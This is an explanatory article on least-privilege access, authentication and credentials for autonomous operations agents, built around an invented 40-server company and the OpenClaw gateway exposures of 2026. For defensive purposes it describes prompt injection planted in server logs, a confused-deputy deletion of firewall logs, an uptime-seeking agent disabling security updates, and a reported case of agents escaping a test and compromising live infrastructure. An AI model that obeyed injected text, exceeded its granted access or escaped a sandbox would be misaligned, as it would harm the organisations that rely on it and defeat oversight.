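# Least-privilege access for autonomous operations agents, from first setup to audit

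## What an operations agent is and why its access is hard to limit

An operations agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on an organisation's computer systems with limited human supervision. It does work that system administrators otherwise do by hand or with scripts, such as finding out why a server has slowed down, restarting a crashed program, freeing disk space or changing a setting. The access it needs to repair a server is often enough to wreck it. The standard safeguard in computer security is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. This principle is half a century old, and it is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs.

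The running example is an invented company with 40 servers, where an operations agent handles 50 alerts a night while one engineer is on call. On each server the agent could in principle perform ten operations: reading metrics (figures such as memory use), reading logs, restarting services, clearing temporary files, installing packages, editing configuration, deleting volumes (the disks that hold data), changing firewall rules, creating users, and reading secrets such as stored passwords and keys. Ten operations on 40 servers make 400 possible permissions, and one permission to read secrets may be more useful to an attacker than all 40 to read metrics.

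### One alert, from arrival to restart

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly in May 2026 with the cyber security agencies of four allied countries, describes an agent as built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. The model is connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read or change something, as well as to outside data sources and a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Two other parts matter for access. Credentials are the keys, tokens, passwords or certificates that let their holder use a system. The command stream consists of the instructions the agent receives and the commands it sends to other systems.

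Suppose that at 02:10 the company's monitoring system raises an alert because the web shop on server 12 has stopped responding.

1. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, puts together one long text: the alert, the standing instructions from the company's engineers, notes from memory and a description of each tool.
2. From this text the model produces a structured request to read the metrics of server 12. The request is only more text, and so far nothing has happened to any server.
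3. The runtime carries out the request, using a credential, and adds the result to the text. Memory use on server 12 climbed until 02:08 and then collapsed.
4. The model requests the logs. They show that the operating system stopped the shop's program when memory ran out.
5. The model requests a restart. The runtime sends the command and the credential to the management service on server 12, which accepts them and restarts the shop.
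6. A second look at the metrics confirms that the shop is working. The agent closes the alert and saves a note about the memory problem.

At four actions per alert, fifty alerts a night lead to 200 actions, and the engineer sees none of them beforehand.

The agent in this story could well reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic's announcement of the standard, presents it as a way to avoid building a separate connector for every data source. A developer makes a system available through an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to that server as an MCP client.

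### What the restart needed, and what the agent could have done

When the restart command arrives, the management service on server 12 should make two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request. The service examines the credential and finds that it belongs to the operations agent. Authorization decides whether the agent may take this particular action. A valid credential is enough only for the first check. The agent is a principal, meaning any person, program or agent that can hold permissions and to which others can trace actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

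A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as restarting services on server 12. The scope of a credential or task is the set of permissions it carries. Handling the 02:10 alert required three permissions on server 12: reading metrics, reading logs and restarting services. The agent's credential might carry all 400 permissions. Nobody could tell from the night's events, because the shop comes back online either way. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal use rarely involves trying them. The list of connected tools doesn't show the agent's scope either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes what an agent can invoke from what someone has authorized it to do.

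An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach, and this can go well beyond its written scope. Suppose the company lets the agent read secrets on server 7, where an administrator once left a key to the company's cloud account. That one permission out of 400 gives the agent control of the cloud account. Permission to install packages is similar, because installation scripts often run with an administrator's rights and can then do nearly anything on the server. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X in any way. To answer, one must check O'Hara's access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the rules for the file, whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on up.

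### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Under least privilege, every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. For the 02:10 alert, least privilege means the agent gets three permissions out of 400 and loses them when the alert closes. They claimed a modest benefit, that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

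The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For the company, this means 200 checks a night. Suppose that at 03:00 the engineer begins repairing the database on server 12 and withdraws the agent's permission to restart anything there. If the management service reuses its approval from 02:10, the agent can still restart the database during the repair. Because of this risk, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the results of earlier checks.

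Two more of the eight principles come up often in work on agents. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and adding permissions. If someone forgets to grant a permission, the resulting refusal quickly reveals the mistake, but a forgotten prohibition may never be noticed. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, for one action. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely.

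A narrow scope and a check on every access are not enough to secure a program that works for several people. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a story he called nearly true about a compiler at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

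Hardy wrote that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use. He noted that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and authorize its use. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

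Like the compiler, an agent that takes requests from many people can use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that can write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, and no component checks whether the insider has permission too.

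### Mistakes, injected instructions and stolen credentials

An agent can do harm without any attacker. In the example, an alert about a full disk might call for clearing temporary files, but an agent that can also delete volumes may misread the situation and delete the shop's orders to free space. The agencies describe a subtler mistake, in which an agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

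In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Server logs are well suited to this because a web server commonly records some of what a visitor's browser sends. An attacker may therefore be able to get a sentence into the logs of server 12 just by visiting the shop. The sentence might claim that the approved fix for this error is to copy the server's secrets into a public support ticket. The model would read it in the same text as the engineers' instructions.

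Developers cannot simply forbid models to act on what they read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that tool documentation is outside text written to change what the agent does. They also stress that a model trained to refuse bad instructions does so only with some probability. In their illustration, a guard that is right 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit.

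Someone who steals the agent's credential can send commands straight to the servers without using the model, so neither the model's training nor the engineers' instructions affect what the thief does. The agencies trace such thefts to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect badly.

If the agent has all 400 permissions, any of these events can lead to deleted volumes on every server. If it has only the three permissions for the 02:10 alert, the mistaken agent cannot delete a volume, the agent cannot read the secrets requested in the planted sentence, and the thief can reach only server 12. The model can still misread an alert, the attacker can still write to the log, and the thief can still copy the credential. Some harm is also possible within the narrow scope, because restarting the shop every minute would keep customers out much as a crash would, and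 the logs may hold personal data.

Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on AI products and noted which security principles each one violated. At least four violated least privilege, and most involved a failure to control where information flows. The cases were meant to show variety, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. In some of the attacks, excess permission was not the main fault.

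### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege assumes that somebody can tell in advance what access a job requires. This is feasible for a phone app. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the developer of an Android app picks permissions from a fixed list, the app does a fixed set of things, and an analyst can read its code to see whether it needs each permission. An agent has no such code, because it works out its steps after it receives the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in GitLab. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By then, the agent's working text may contain words that strangers wrote on the issue page, so it is no longer safe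 to use that text to decide what to permit. Erasing the text first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned so far.

The company faces this problem 50 times a night. When an alert arrives, nobody knows whether the fix will be to restart something, clear temporary files or change the configuration until the agent has read the logs, and it needs access to do that. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, and that different routes to the same goal require different permissions. The easy workaround is to give the agent permanent access, on all 40 servers, to whatever any alert might ever require. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as an open question how to establish least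 privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

The person who gives the task may also be unable to write the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review published in September 2026 by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, uses the example "triage these tickets". This instruction expresses a goal, but a machine that enforces limits must be given the operations the user allows, on which objects, for which recipients, for how long, and how far the agent may delegate the work. An engineer who types "keep the shop up tonight" has supplied none of this and may not know all 40 servers well enough to supply it. At 02:10 there was only a monitoring system and no engineer. A model could be asked to derive the policy from the task, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that tasks are often too vague for that, and that the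 context needed to fill the gaps includes untrusted text.

It can also be unclear whose authority an agent is using. In an ordinary program, the user who makes a request is often also the user whose permissions apply. With an agent, the requester, the model that chooses the action and the runtime that holds the credential can all be separate. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in a five-layer hierarchy, numbered 0 to 4.

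| Layer | Who or what it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user, the source of legitimate authority | The on-call engineer |
| 1 | The operator, which sets policy and provides credentials | The company's infrastructure team |
| 2 | The orchestrator, the agent that plans and selects tools | The operations agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which take over parts of the task | A helper agent that searches logs |
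| 4 | Tool endpoints, which carry out the action | The management service and log store of each server |

Authority should flow down this hierarchy through delegation, in which each party passes on part of its authority, and it should narrow at each step. The helper that searches logs for the operations agent doesn't need permission to restart anything, so the agent should not pass that permission on. Information also flows up the hierarchy, because the log store in Layer 4 answers commands with text that can include whatever a visitor to the shop managed to write. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the agent acts on content from Layer 4 with the authority of Layer 0. A server that checks only the agent's credential cannot distinguish a restart the engineer wanted from one a stranger suggested in a log line. Surapani and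 colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself.

It is debatable how much of this is new. In a later post, writers at NIST describe many of the identity and authorization problems of agents as the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades, and Surapani and colleagues don't claim that any single principle they use is new. That seems right for over-broad credentials and for the separation between requester and credential holder, which Hardy described in 1988, but it is less convincing for the unknown plan. Somebody could in principle have inspected the fixed code of Hardy's compiler before granting it the extra permission, whereas the company's agent had no plan for the 02:10 alert that anyone could inspect before the alert arrived.

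### The Five Eyes guidance and actual use

The most official advice on the subject so far is the May 2026 joint guidance from six agencies representing all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

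The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs, or from someone impersonating it. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up, which is a failure of complete mediation. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, or that an attacker manipulates. Structural risks arise from the links among agents, tools and outside components, through which one fault can spread. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards which component caused an action. The categories overlap. The patching agent that deleted the firewall logs appears under behaviour, although its unlimited write access made the deletion possible.

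The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether some repetitive work needs an agent or could be stopped.

Organisations have already gone past this. The agencies acknowledge in their opening sentence that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Other figures suggest rapid growth. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on other systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start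 of the year. These figures are a better measure of developers' interest than of risk, because automated builds can inflate download counts and a published tool may have no users.

Applied strictly, the advice would leave the invented company's agent with little to do. Reading metrics is probably low-risk. Reading logs may not be, if they hold customers' data, and restarting the web shop in the middle of the night interrupts the business. The advice clearly rules out deleting volumes, changing firewall rules, creating users and reading secrets. Yet much of the guidance covers agents that do more than the advice allows. It calls for human approval before high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and for credentials that exist only while a privileged action is carried out. The agencies reconcile the two by recommending that organisations start with clearly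 defined low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access in steps, after continuous evaluation.

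## Why authentication and limits must come before access

A credential works as soon as someone issues it, even if nobody has decided who may command the agent or what the agent may do. The company can therefore widen access gradually, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, only if it limits the agent's permissions from the first day. If it starts the agent with all 400 permissions, it will later have to take permissions away from a system that people already rely on.

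### Six steps, with live systems last

1. Register the agent and name its owner. The company enters the agent in an inventory as a principal of its own, next to the name of a person who answers for it. IDC (2026), a market research firm, advises companies to keep such an inventory for every agent in production, including its version, its data sources and the outside tools it can reach. Without an owner, nobody knows at 03:00 who may switch the agent off, and when a trial ends nobody cancels the credential.

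2. Authenticate everyone who can command the agent. In the example this means the on-call engineer and the monitoring system, and it applies to every way in, including chat channels, web pages and setup screens. Until the company does this, anyone who can reach the agent over the network can use its permissions, and the records cannot reliably show who asked for what.

3. Write the scope. A cautious first version for the company would be reading metrics and reading logs on all 40 servers, which makes 80 permissions out of 400. If nobody writes a scope, whoever creates the credential has nothing to base its limits on, and later reviewers can't tell an intended permission from a leftover one.

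4. Issue a credential that carries only that scope. Delivering this first credential safely is a problem of its own. The usual shortcut is to lend the agent an administrator's credential for the time being, and then the written scope limits nothing.

5. Test that forbidden actions fail. The infrastructure team sends commands without a credential and with a false one, from outside the company's network as well as from inside. It then uses the agent's own credential to try to delete a volume and read a secret. The volume and the secret should be dummies, in case the limit doesn't work. A team that skips these tests may never learn of a broken limit, because permitted work succeeds either way.

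6. Connect the agent to live systems. This is the only step that the company can delay without weakening its protection.

Steps 2 and 3 must both come before step 4, but they can happen in either order because the agent does not yet have a credential that anyone could misuse.

In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio holds the business leader who approved an agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. He would keep an agent out of production if nobody can name its owner.

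### Thirty-two hours with every permission

Suppose the company works in the wrong order. At 09:00, an administrator gives the agent an administrator's credential so it can start immediately. The team adds authentication at 17:00 and reduces the permissions at 17:00 the next day.

| Period | Who can command the agent | Permissions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 17:00, first day | Anyone who can reach it | 400 | 8 hours |
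| 17:00, first day, to 17:00, second day | Authenticated callers | 400 | 24 hours |
| From 17:00, second day | Authenticated callers | 80 | Until the next change |

The agent is open to any caller for 8 hours and holds all 400 permissions for 32 hours. The risk during those 8 hours depends on whether the agent accepts commands only from an internal network, where any employee or infected laptop could send them, or from the public internet, where anyone could.

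Eight hours is also short compared with the time companies take to detect and respond to an incident. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 heads of security at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. If a stranger sent the first command at 09:10, such a company would notice at about 16:10 and finish its response shortly after midnight. A company with one engineer on call may well be slower.

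Authentication at 17:00 stops strangers from commanding the agent directly, but an instruction planted in a log line reaches the model without any login. If the model follows that instruction, or misreads an alert, the agent can still delete volumes on every server.

The safe order needn't involve more work. If the same preparation takes until 17:00 on the second day, the agent starts then with 80 permissions. Closing both windows of exposure means the engineer handles one more night of 50 alerts the old way.

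### Why a later fix does not repair the damage

Reducing the agent's permissions limits what it can do from then on but doesn't affect a password that someone copied at 11:00. In the example, a caller could have used the agent to read the cloud key on server 7 and then stopped using the agent. The key would still work from any computer until the company cancelled it.

Adding authentication and limits later also does not undo changes a caller made while access was open. The caller could have created a user account, installed a package that accepts remote commands, or opened a port in the firewall, and all of these would keep working without the agent's credential.

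An attack can also persist in the agent's own settings. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes such a case in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. The developers had tried to protect sensitive settings by listing the ones the model must not change, but the list fell behind as they added new settings. A model misled by injected text, if it had access to an owner-only tool, could therefore make unsafe changes to command execution, network behaviour or credential forwarding, and these could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the developers switched to a list of permitted changes and blocked all others, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

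If the company cannot rule out an intrusion, the repair is much larger than the setup would have been. It has to do the following, roughly in this order:

- Cancel the agent's administrator credential and every secret that the agent could read on the 40 servers, along with any session or token that someone could have created with those secrets.
- Rebuild the servers from copies made before 09:00 on the first day, since the agent could install software on all of them. Firewall rules and user accounts need the same treatment, in the cloud account as well.
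- Reinstall the agent's runtime, restore its settings from a trusted copy and discard the notes in its memory from the open period.
- Issue new secrets, and only to rebuilt machines. A program planted on an old server could otherwise read the new secrets as soon as they arrive.

Replacing a secret in this way is called rotation, and it is easy to leave half done. The checklist in OpenClaw's *Network exposure* documentation has the owner set a new secret, update the clients that use it and then verify that the old one no longer works. Rotation cannot fix some losses. If the logs held customers' addresses, the company cannot make those addresses private again.

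Checking what happened during the 8 hours could spare the company all this, but only if it kept records somewhere the agent could not alter. An intruder with all 400 permissions could have edited the logs on the servers.

### The exposed OpenClaw gateways of early 2026

OpenClaw went through this sequence in public. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then renamed it OpenClaw by the end of that week. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can send messages, manage calendars, edit files and run commands. It is a personal assistant and was not built to look after a company's servers, but its central component, the gateway, has the same position as the runtime in the invented company's agent. SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenClaw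 AI assistant surge sparks major security fears* (2026) explains that the gateway passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the tools.

In *Caught in the Wild*, a Pillar Security report, Fogel and Cohen (2026) worked out from the source code what a caller could get from the gateway. One request returned its configuration in plain text, including Anthropic and OpenAI API keys, the gateway's own token or password, and tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack. Another returned everything the user had discussed with the assistant. A third listed connected machines, which an intruder could target next. The code did not hide sensitive fields because the gateway was designed to let anyone who had passed authentication see everything.

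That design left authentication as the only barrier, and it was optional. If the owner had set neither a token nor a password, the gateway accepted every caller.

An owner who had set a password could still be exposed, because the gateway gave special treatment to connections from its own machine. Programs recognise such local connections by the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself. Treating them as the owner's is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach. Many people, however, put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to a service behind it. With the proxy on the same machine, the failure went like this:

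1. A stranger sends a request to the proxy from anywhere in the world.
2. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway, from 127.0.0.1, and forwards the request.
3. The gateway looks at the address of the connection, which is the proxy's, and concludes that the request is local.
4. The gateway skips authentication and carries out the request.

The proxy normally adds the stranger's real address to the request, but the gateway used that address properly only if the owner had listed the proxy in a particular setting. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reported the flaw, and the developers fixed it on 26 January 2026.

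On the same day, the developers made authentication mandatory by removing the mode called "none". The changelog in *fix: harden gateway auth defaults* marks this as a breaking change, meaning one that can stop existing installations from working. It also lists the version as unreleased, so users got the protection only by installing a later release. *Security*, a later code change by the contributor gumadeiras, relaxed the rule a little. It has the gateway generate a token at startup if the owner hasn't set one, and it brings back "none", but only as a deliberate choice for a gateway that accepts local connections.

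GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an advisory of 17 February, describes the same faulty assumption about local connections in a separate endpoint that receives messages from the program BlueBubbles. When that endpoint was behind a reverse proxy, strangers could bypass the password its owner had set. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw no longer treats a connection as local if it shows signs of having passed through an unlisted proxy.

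Requiring authentication also does not limit what an authenticated caller can do. OpenClaw warns that the shared token gives full operator access for web requests, and that a caller who uses it to request a narrower scope still gets full access. Anyone who obtains the token, for instance by stealing it through a browser, has the same access as the owner.

### Reachable and unauthenticated gateways

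Published figures for exposed gateways vary greatly, largely because they measure different things. A gateway is reachable if it responds to strangers over the internet, and unauthenticated if it also accepts their commands.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* has the best-documented count of reachable gateways. Censys, which scans the internet, searched for the title of the gateway's control page and found 21,639 instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of them required a token before a visitor could do anything. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported a total of more than 30,000 over the 13 days from 27 January to 8 February. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), citing Censys data, reports that the number had fallen from a February peak to 63,070 live instances by 31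 March, still nearly three times the January figure.

Counts of unauthenticated gateways are much lower and less well supported. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, mentions more than 900. The blog HackingPassion gives a second-hand account of O'Reilly's search, which found over 1,800 control pages. Eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the others "fell somewhere in between". Because most of the pages are in that undefined middle group, these figures don't give a reliable share of open gateways. It would be wrong to say that 21,639 people had left their assistants open to anyone, but gateways that require a token are not necessarily safe. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, points out that attackers can identify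 a reachable gateway, look for flaws in it and try to guess its token.

Attackers were already looking for gateways when Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that imitated one and recorded who contacted it. The first probes came within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests written for this software. Some tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and targeted the gateway directly. In one session, a visitor confirmed that the gateway was real, listed its agents and conversations, and then asked for the configuration. Others requested an outdated version of the connection protocol, apparently hoping to find a gateway without the January fixes, or pretended to be the official control page.

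The sample was small, with seven internet addresses accounting for all the traffic in the report and one of them sending 67% of it. Some of the attempts to run commands could not have worked, because the gateway had no such function. Fogel and Cohen measured how quickly attackers find a program in the week it becomes famous, and attackers might take longer to find a company's private agent. Still, discovery took only minutes, so even a far slower discovery would fall within the invented company's 8-hour open window if its agent were on the public internet.

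### A setup endpoint outside the login

Three months after authentication became mandatory, OpenClaw's developers fixed another access flaw. When the gateway's control page opens in a browser, it fetches some initial settings from an endpoint, an address at which a program answers requests. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) records that in versions up to 2026.4.21, this endpoint answered requests that lacked a valid token, even when the owner had turned authentication on. Its replies could include sensitive settings intended only for people who had logged in.

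The flaw was less serious than January's flaws because it let a stranger read some settings but not give commands. The advisory, published on 4 May, rates it 6.9 out of 10. OSV's parallel entry, *CVE-2026-44994* (2026), published a week later, rates it 6.3. Both scores are medium, and there is no mention of an actual attack in either entry.

The flaw could have exposed even an owner who had done every setup step correctly and in order. Turning authentication on protects only the endpoints whose code checks for it, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked. In version 2026.4.22, the developers put requests for the initial settings through the same check as the control page's other reads. They also added automatic tests to confirm that the endpoint refuses callers without a token and answers those with a valid one. In step 5, the invented company can list every endpoint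 of its agent, try each one without a credential, and repeat the test after each update.

### Why teams connect first

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers published in October 2026, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Illumio, which commissioned the survey (TechRadar, *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*), sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from the finding. The question was also broad, because "AI tools" includes much besides operations agents and each respondent decided what the right safeguards were. The result therefore shows that many organisations recognise they did things in the wrong order, but not how many gave an agent live administrator access.

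Most respondents to the same survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, which made it the least common choice.

Convenience explains part of this. OpenClaw's documentation advised users to reach the gateway through an encrypted tunnel, but Underhill notes that many users put it directly on the internet because that was easier. An administrator's credential is also convenient, because the agent works at the first attempt and nobody has to find out which of 400 permissions is missing.

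An agent needs a written scope even for a trial, because a trial on live systems uses real credentials. A team that may drop the agent in a month sees little reason to write one. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots and that many of these left working credentials behind, though the press release doesn't give a number. TechInformed adds that the survey covered 202 decision-makers and that Cequence, which sells protection for agents, commissioned it.

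Competition adds pressure to deploy quickly. In an Economist Enterprise survey supported by the security company Rubrik, 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, according to AAP.

Nandakumara explains that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". The incentives he describes are real, though readers may discount his account because Illumio sells the remedy. At 17:00 on the second day, the invented company would have to remove 320 permissions from an agent that has just completed its first night, without knowing which removal will break something.

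### Starting before the needs are known

A company can set an agent's first limits without predicting every plan the agent will make. The best argument for connecting the agent first is that nobody can know its needs before it has worked, and this is partly right, because an agent forms its plan only after it has seen the alert. But even if the company doesn't know whether tonight's alerts will require a restart or a configuration change, it can still be sure that the agent doesn't need to create users to diagnose a slow web shop. Nandakumara advises organisations to write down the three or four things the agent needs to do and limit it to those.

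The team can learn the rest without giving the agent power over live systems, for example by letting it work on copies. At 50 alerts a night, the company has about 1,500 alerts from the past month. It can copy a few servers, feed the agent old alerts with the logs from those nights, and record which operations the agent requests. The team must first replace the real passwords and keys on the copies, remove customers' data where it can, and cut the copies off from the live network. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, AI agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

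The alternative is read-only access to the live servers, which IDC recommends as the default for agents. This access excludes secrets. With the 80 permissions from step 3, the company's agent reads metrics and logs, finds the likely cause and suggests a repair, which the engineer carries out. After two weeks, the company has about 700 alerts, each with the agent's suggestion and a record of what the engineer did. If restarts solved 300 of them and none required a new firewall rule, the team has evidence for which permissions to add in the later stages.

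Both methods have drawbacks. A read-only agent that posts its suggestions to a public ticket can leak what it reads, so the company has to control where the suggestions go. The engineer also still has to get up at night. A rare problem may not appear in two weeks or in a month of old alerts, so the agent will lack a permission it needs when the problem does occur. The engineer will then see a refused command and make the repair by hand.

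## Giving the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The invented company has written a scope of 80 permissions for reading metrics and logs on 40 servers. It now needs a credential that grants these permissions, and must decide whose credential it will be. Letting the agent log in as the on-call engineer or use another program's account would be quickest and would work at the first attempt, but the agent would then have more than 80 permissions, and the records would not clearly show what it did.

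### A borrowed login, a shared account or a separate identity

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose the company already has one for its backup program and deployment script, and the account can perform five operations on each of 40 servers, for a total of 200 permissions.

| | Engineer's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | All 400 permissions, and the engineer's email | 200 permissions | 80 permissions |
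| What the log shows | The engineer read the logs of server 12 | The service account read them | The operations agent read them |
| How to revoke access | Change the engineer's password and end all sessions, which locks the engineer out too | Replace the shared secret, which stops backups and deployments until they have the new one | Disable the agent's identity, which affects no other user or program |

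NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, reports that people often give agents their personal and work credentials. Others let an agent act as them without sharing a password, by running it on their own laptop under their own account. MCP's elicitation function lets a user supply more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password, although this goes against the protocol's guidance.

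When an agent uses an engineer's login, neither the engineer nor the company can rely on the log to establish who did what. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that an entry under an employee's name doesn't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route. If a volume was deleted at 02:10, an engineer who was asleep could not use the log to prove they didn't do it, and an engineer who did delete it could blame the agent.

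Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a stated purpose. It advises keeping that identity stable and limiting how long the agent's permissions and tokens last. An agent set up this way would keep the same name in the records all year, even though each of its credentials lasts only minutes.

Even when an agent has its own name, a log of its actions can be accurate and still omit who asked for them, which an investigator also needs to know. Permit.io's *Least Privilege in AI Agents and Agentic Identity* describes a hypothetical log that shows only that an account called "ai-agent-prod" exported a file, updated a record and called a billing service.

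### Acting for a user within the agent's own limits

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes work that a person requests from work that an agent starts because of an event, a schedule or an alarm. The company's agent does both. The monitoring system sends it alerts, the engineer may ask it at 03:00 why server 12 is slow, and developers may ask similar questions during the day.

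When an agent acts on someone's request, there is a good case for applying that person's access limits to the agent. This rule would have stopped the insider's request in the Five Eyes agencies' example of the deleted firewall logs. It also means the company doesn't have to write a second set of rules about what each employee may see through the agent.

The user's permissions are often far too broad for an agent, though. The engineer holds all 400 permissions, and an agent with the same access could delete a volume after reading a log line planted by an attacker. This is a reason to trust the agent less than the engineer. FedScoop gives the example of an acquisition specialist who has access to several document stores. An agent that summarises documents from one of them needs to read only that one.

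The company can apply both limits by allowing an action only if the user and the agent each hold the permission. The engineer's 400 permissions include all 80 of the agent's, so the engineer can use all 80 through the agent. A developer who holds all ten operations on servers 10, 11 and 12 has 30 permissions, but can use only six of them through the agent, those for reading metrics and logs on the three servers. The developer cannot use the agent to read the logs of server 20, and a planted instruction cannot make the agent delete volumes, even though the developer has the right to do so.

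To apply both limits, the company's systems need to know both names. A token can carry them. It is a short piece of data that an issuer signs digitally and a program presents with each request. For the engineer's question at 03:00, the main fields could look like this:

| Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The on-call engineer | Identifies whose request this is |
| Actor | The operations agent | Identifies who is carrying it out |
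| Audience | The log store of server 12 | Other services refuse the token |
| Scope | Read logs | The log store refuses any other operation |
| Expiry | 03:15 | The token stops working after 15 minutes |

At 02:10 there was no user, so a token for that alert should name only the agent. Adding the engineer's name would make the record false. The company can still trace the action to a person through the inventory, which lists the agent's owner.

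### The first credential, without a stored secret

To get a token, the agent must prove its identity to the issuer. If it uses a password, somebody has to store the password in a file the agent can read, and an intruder who finds the file can copy it. Encrypting the file leaves the same problem, because somebody then has to store the decryption key where the agent can read it.

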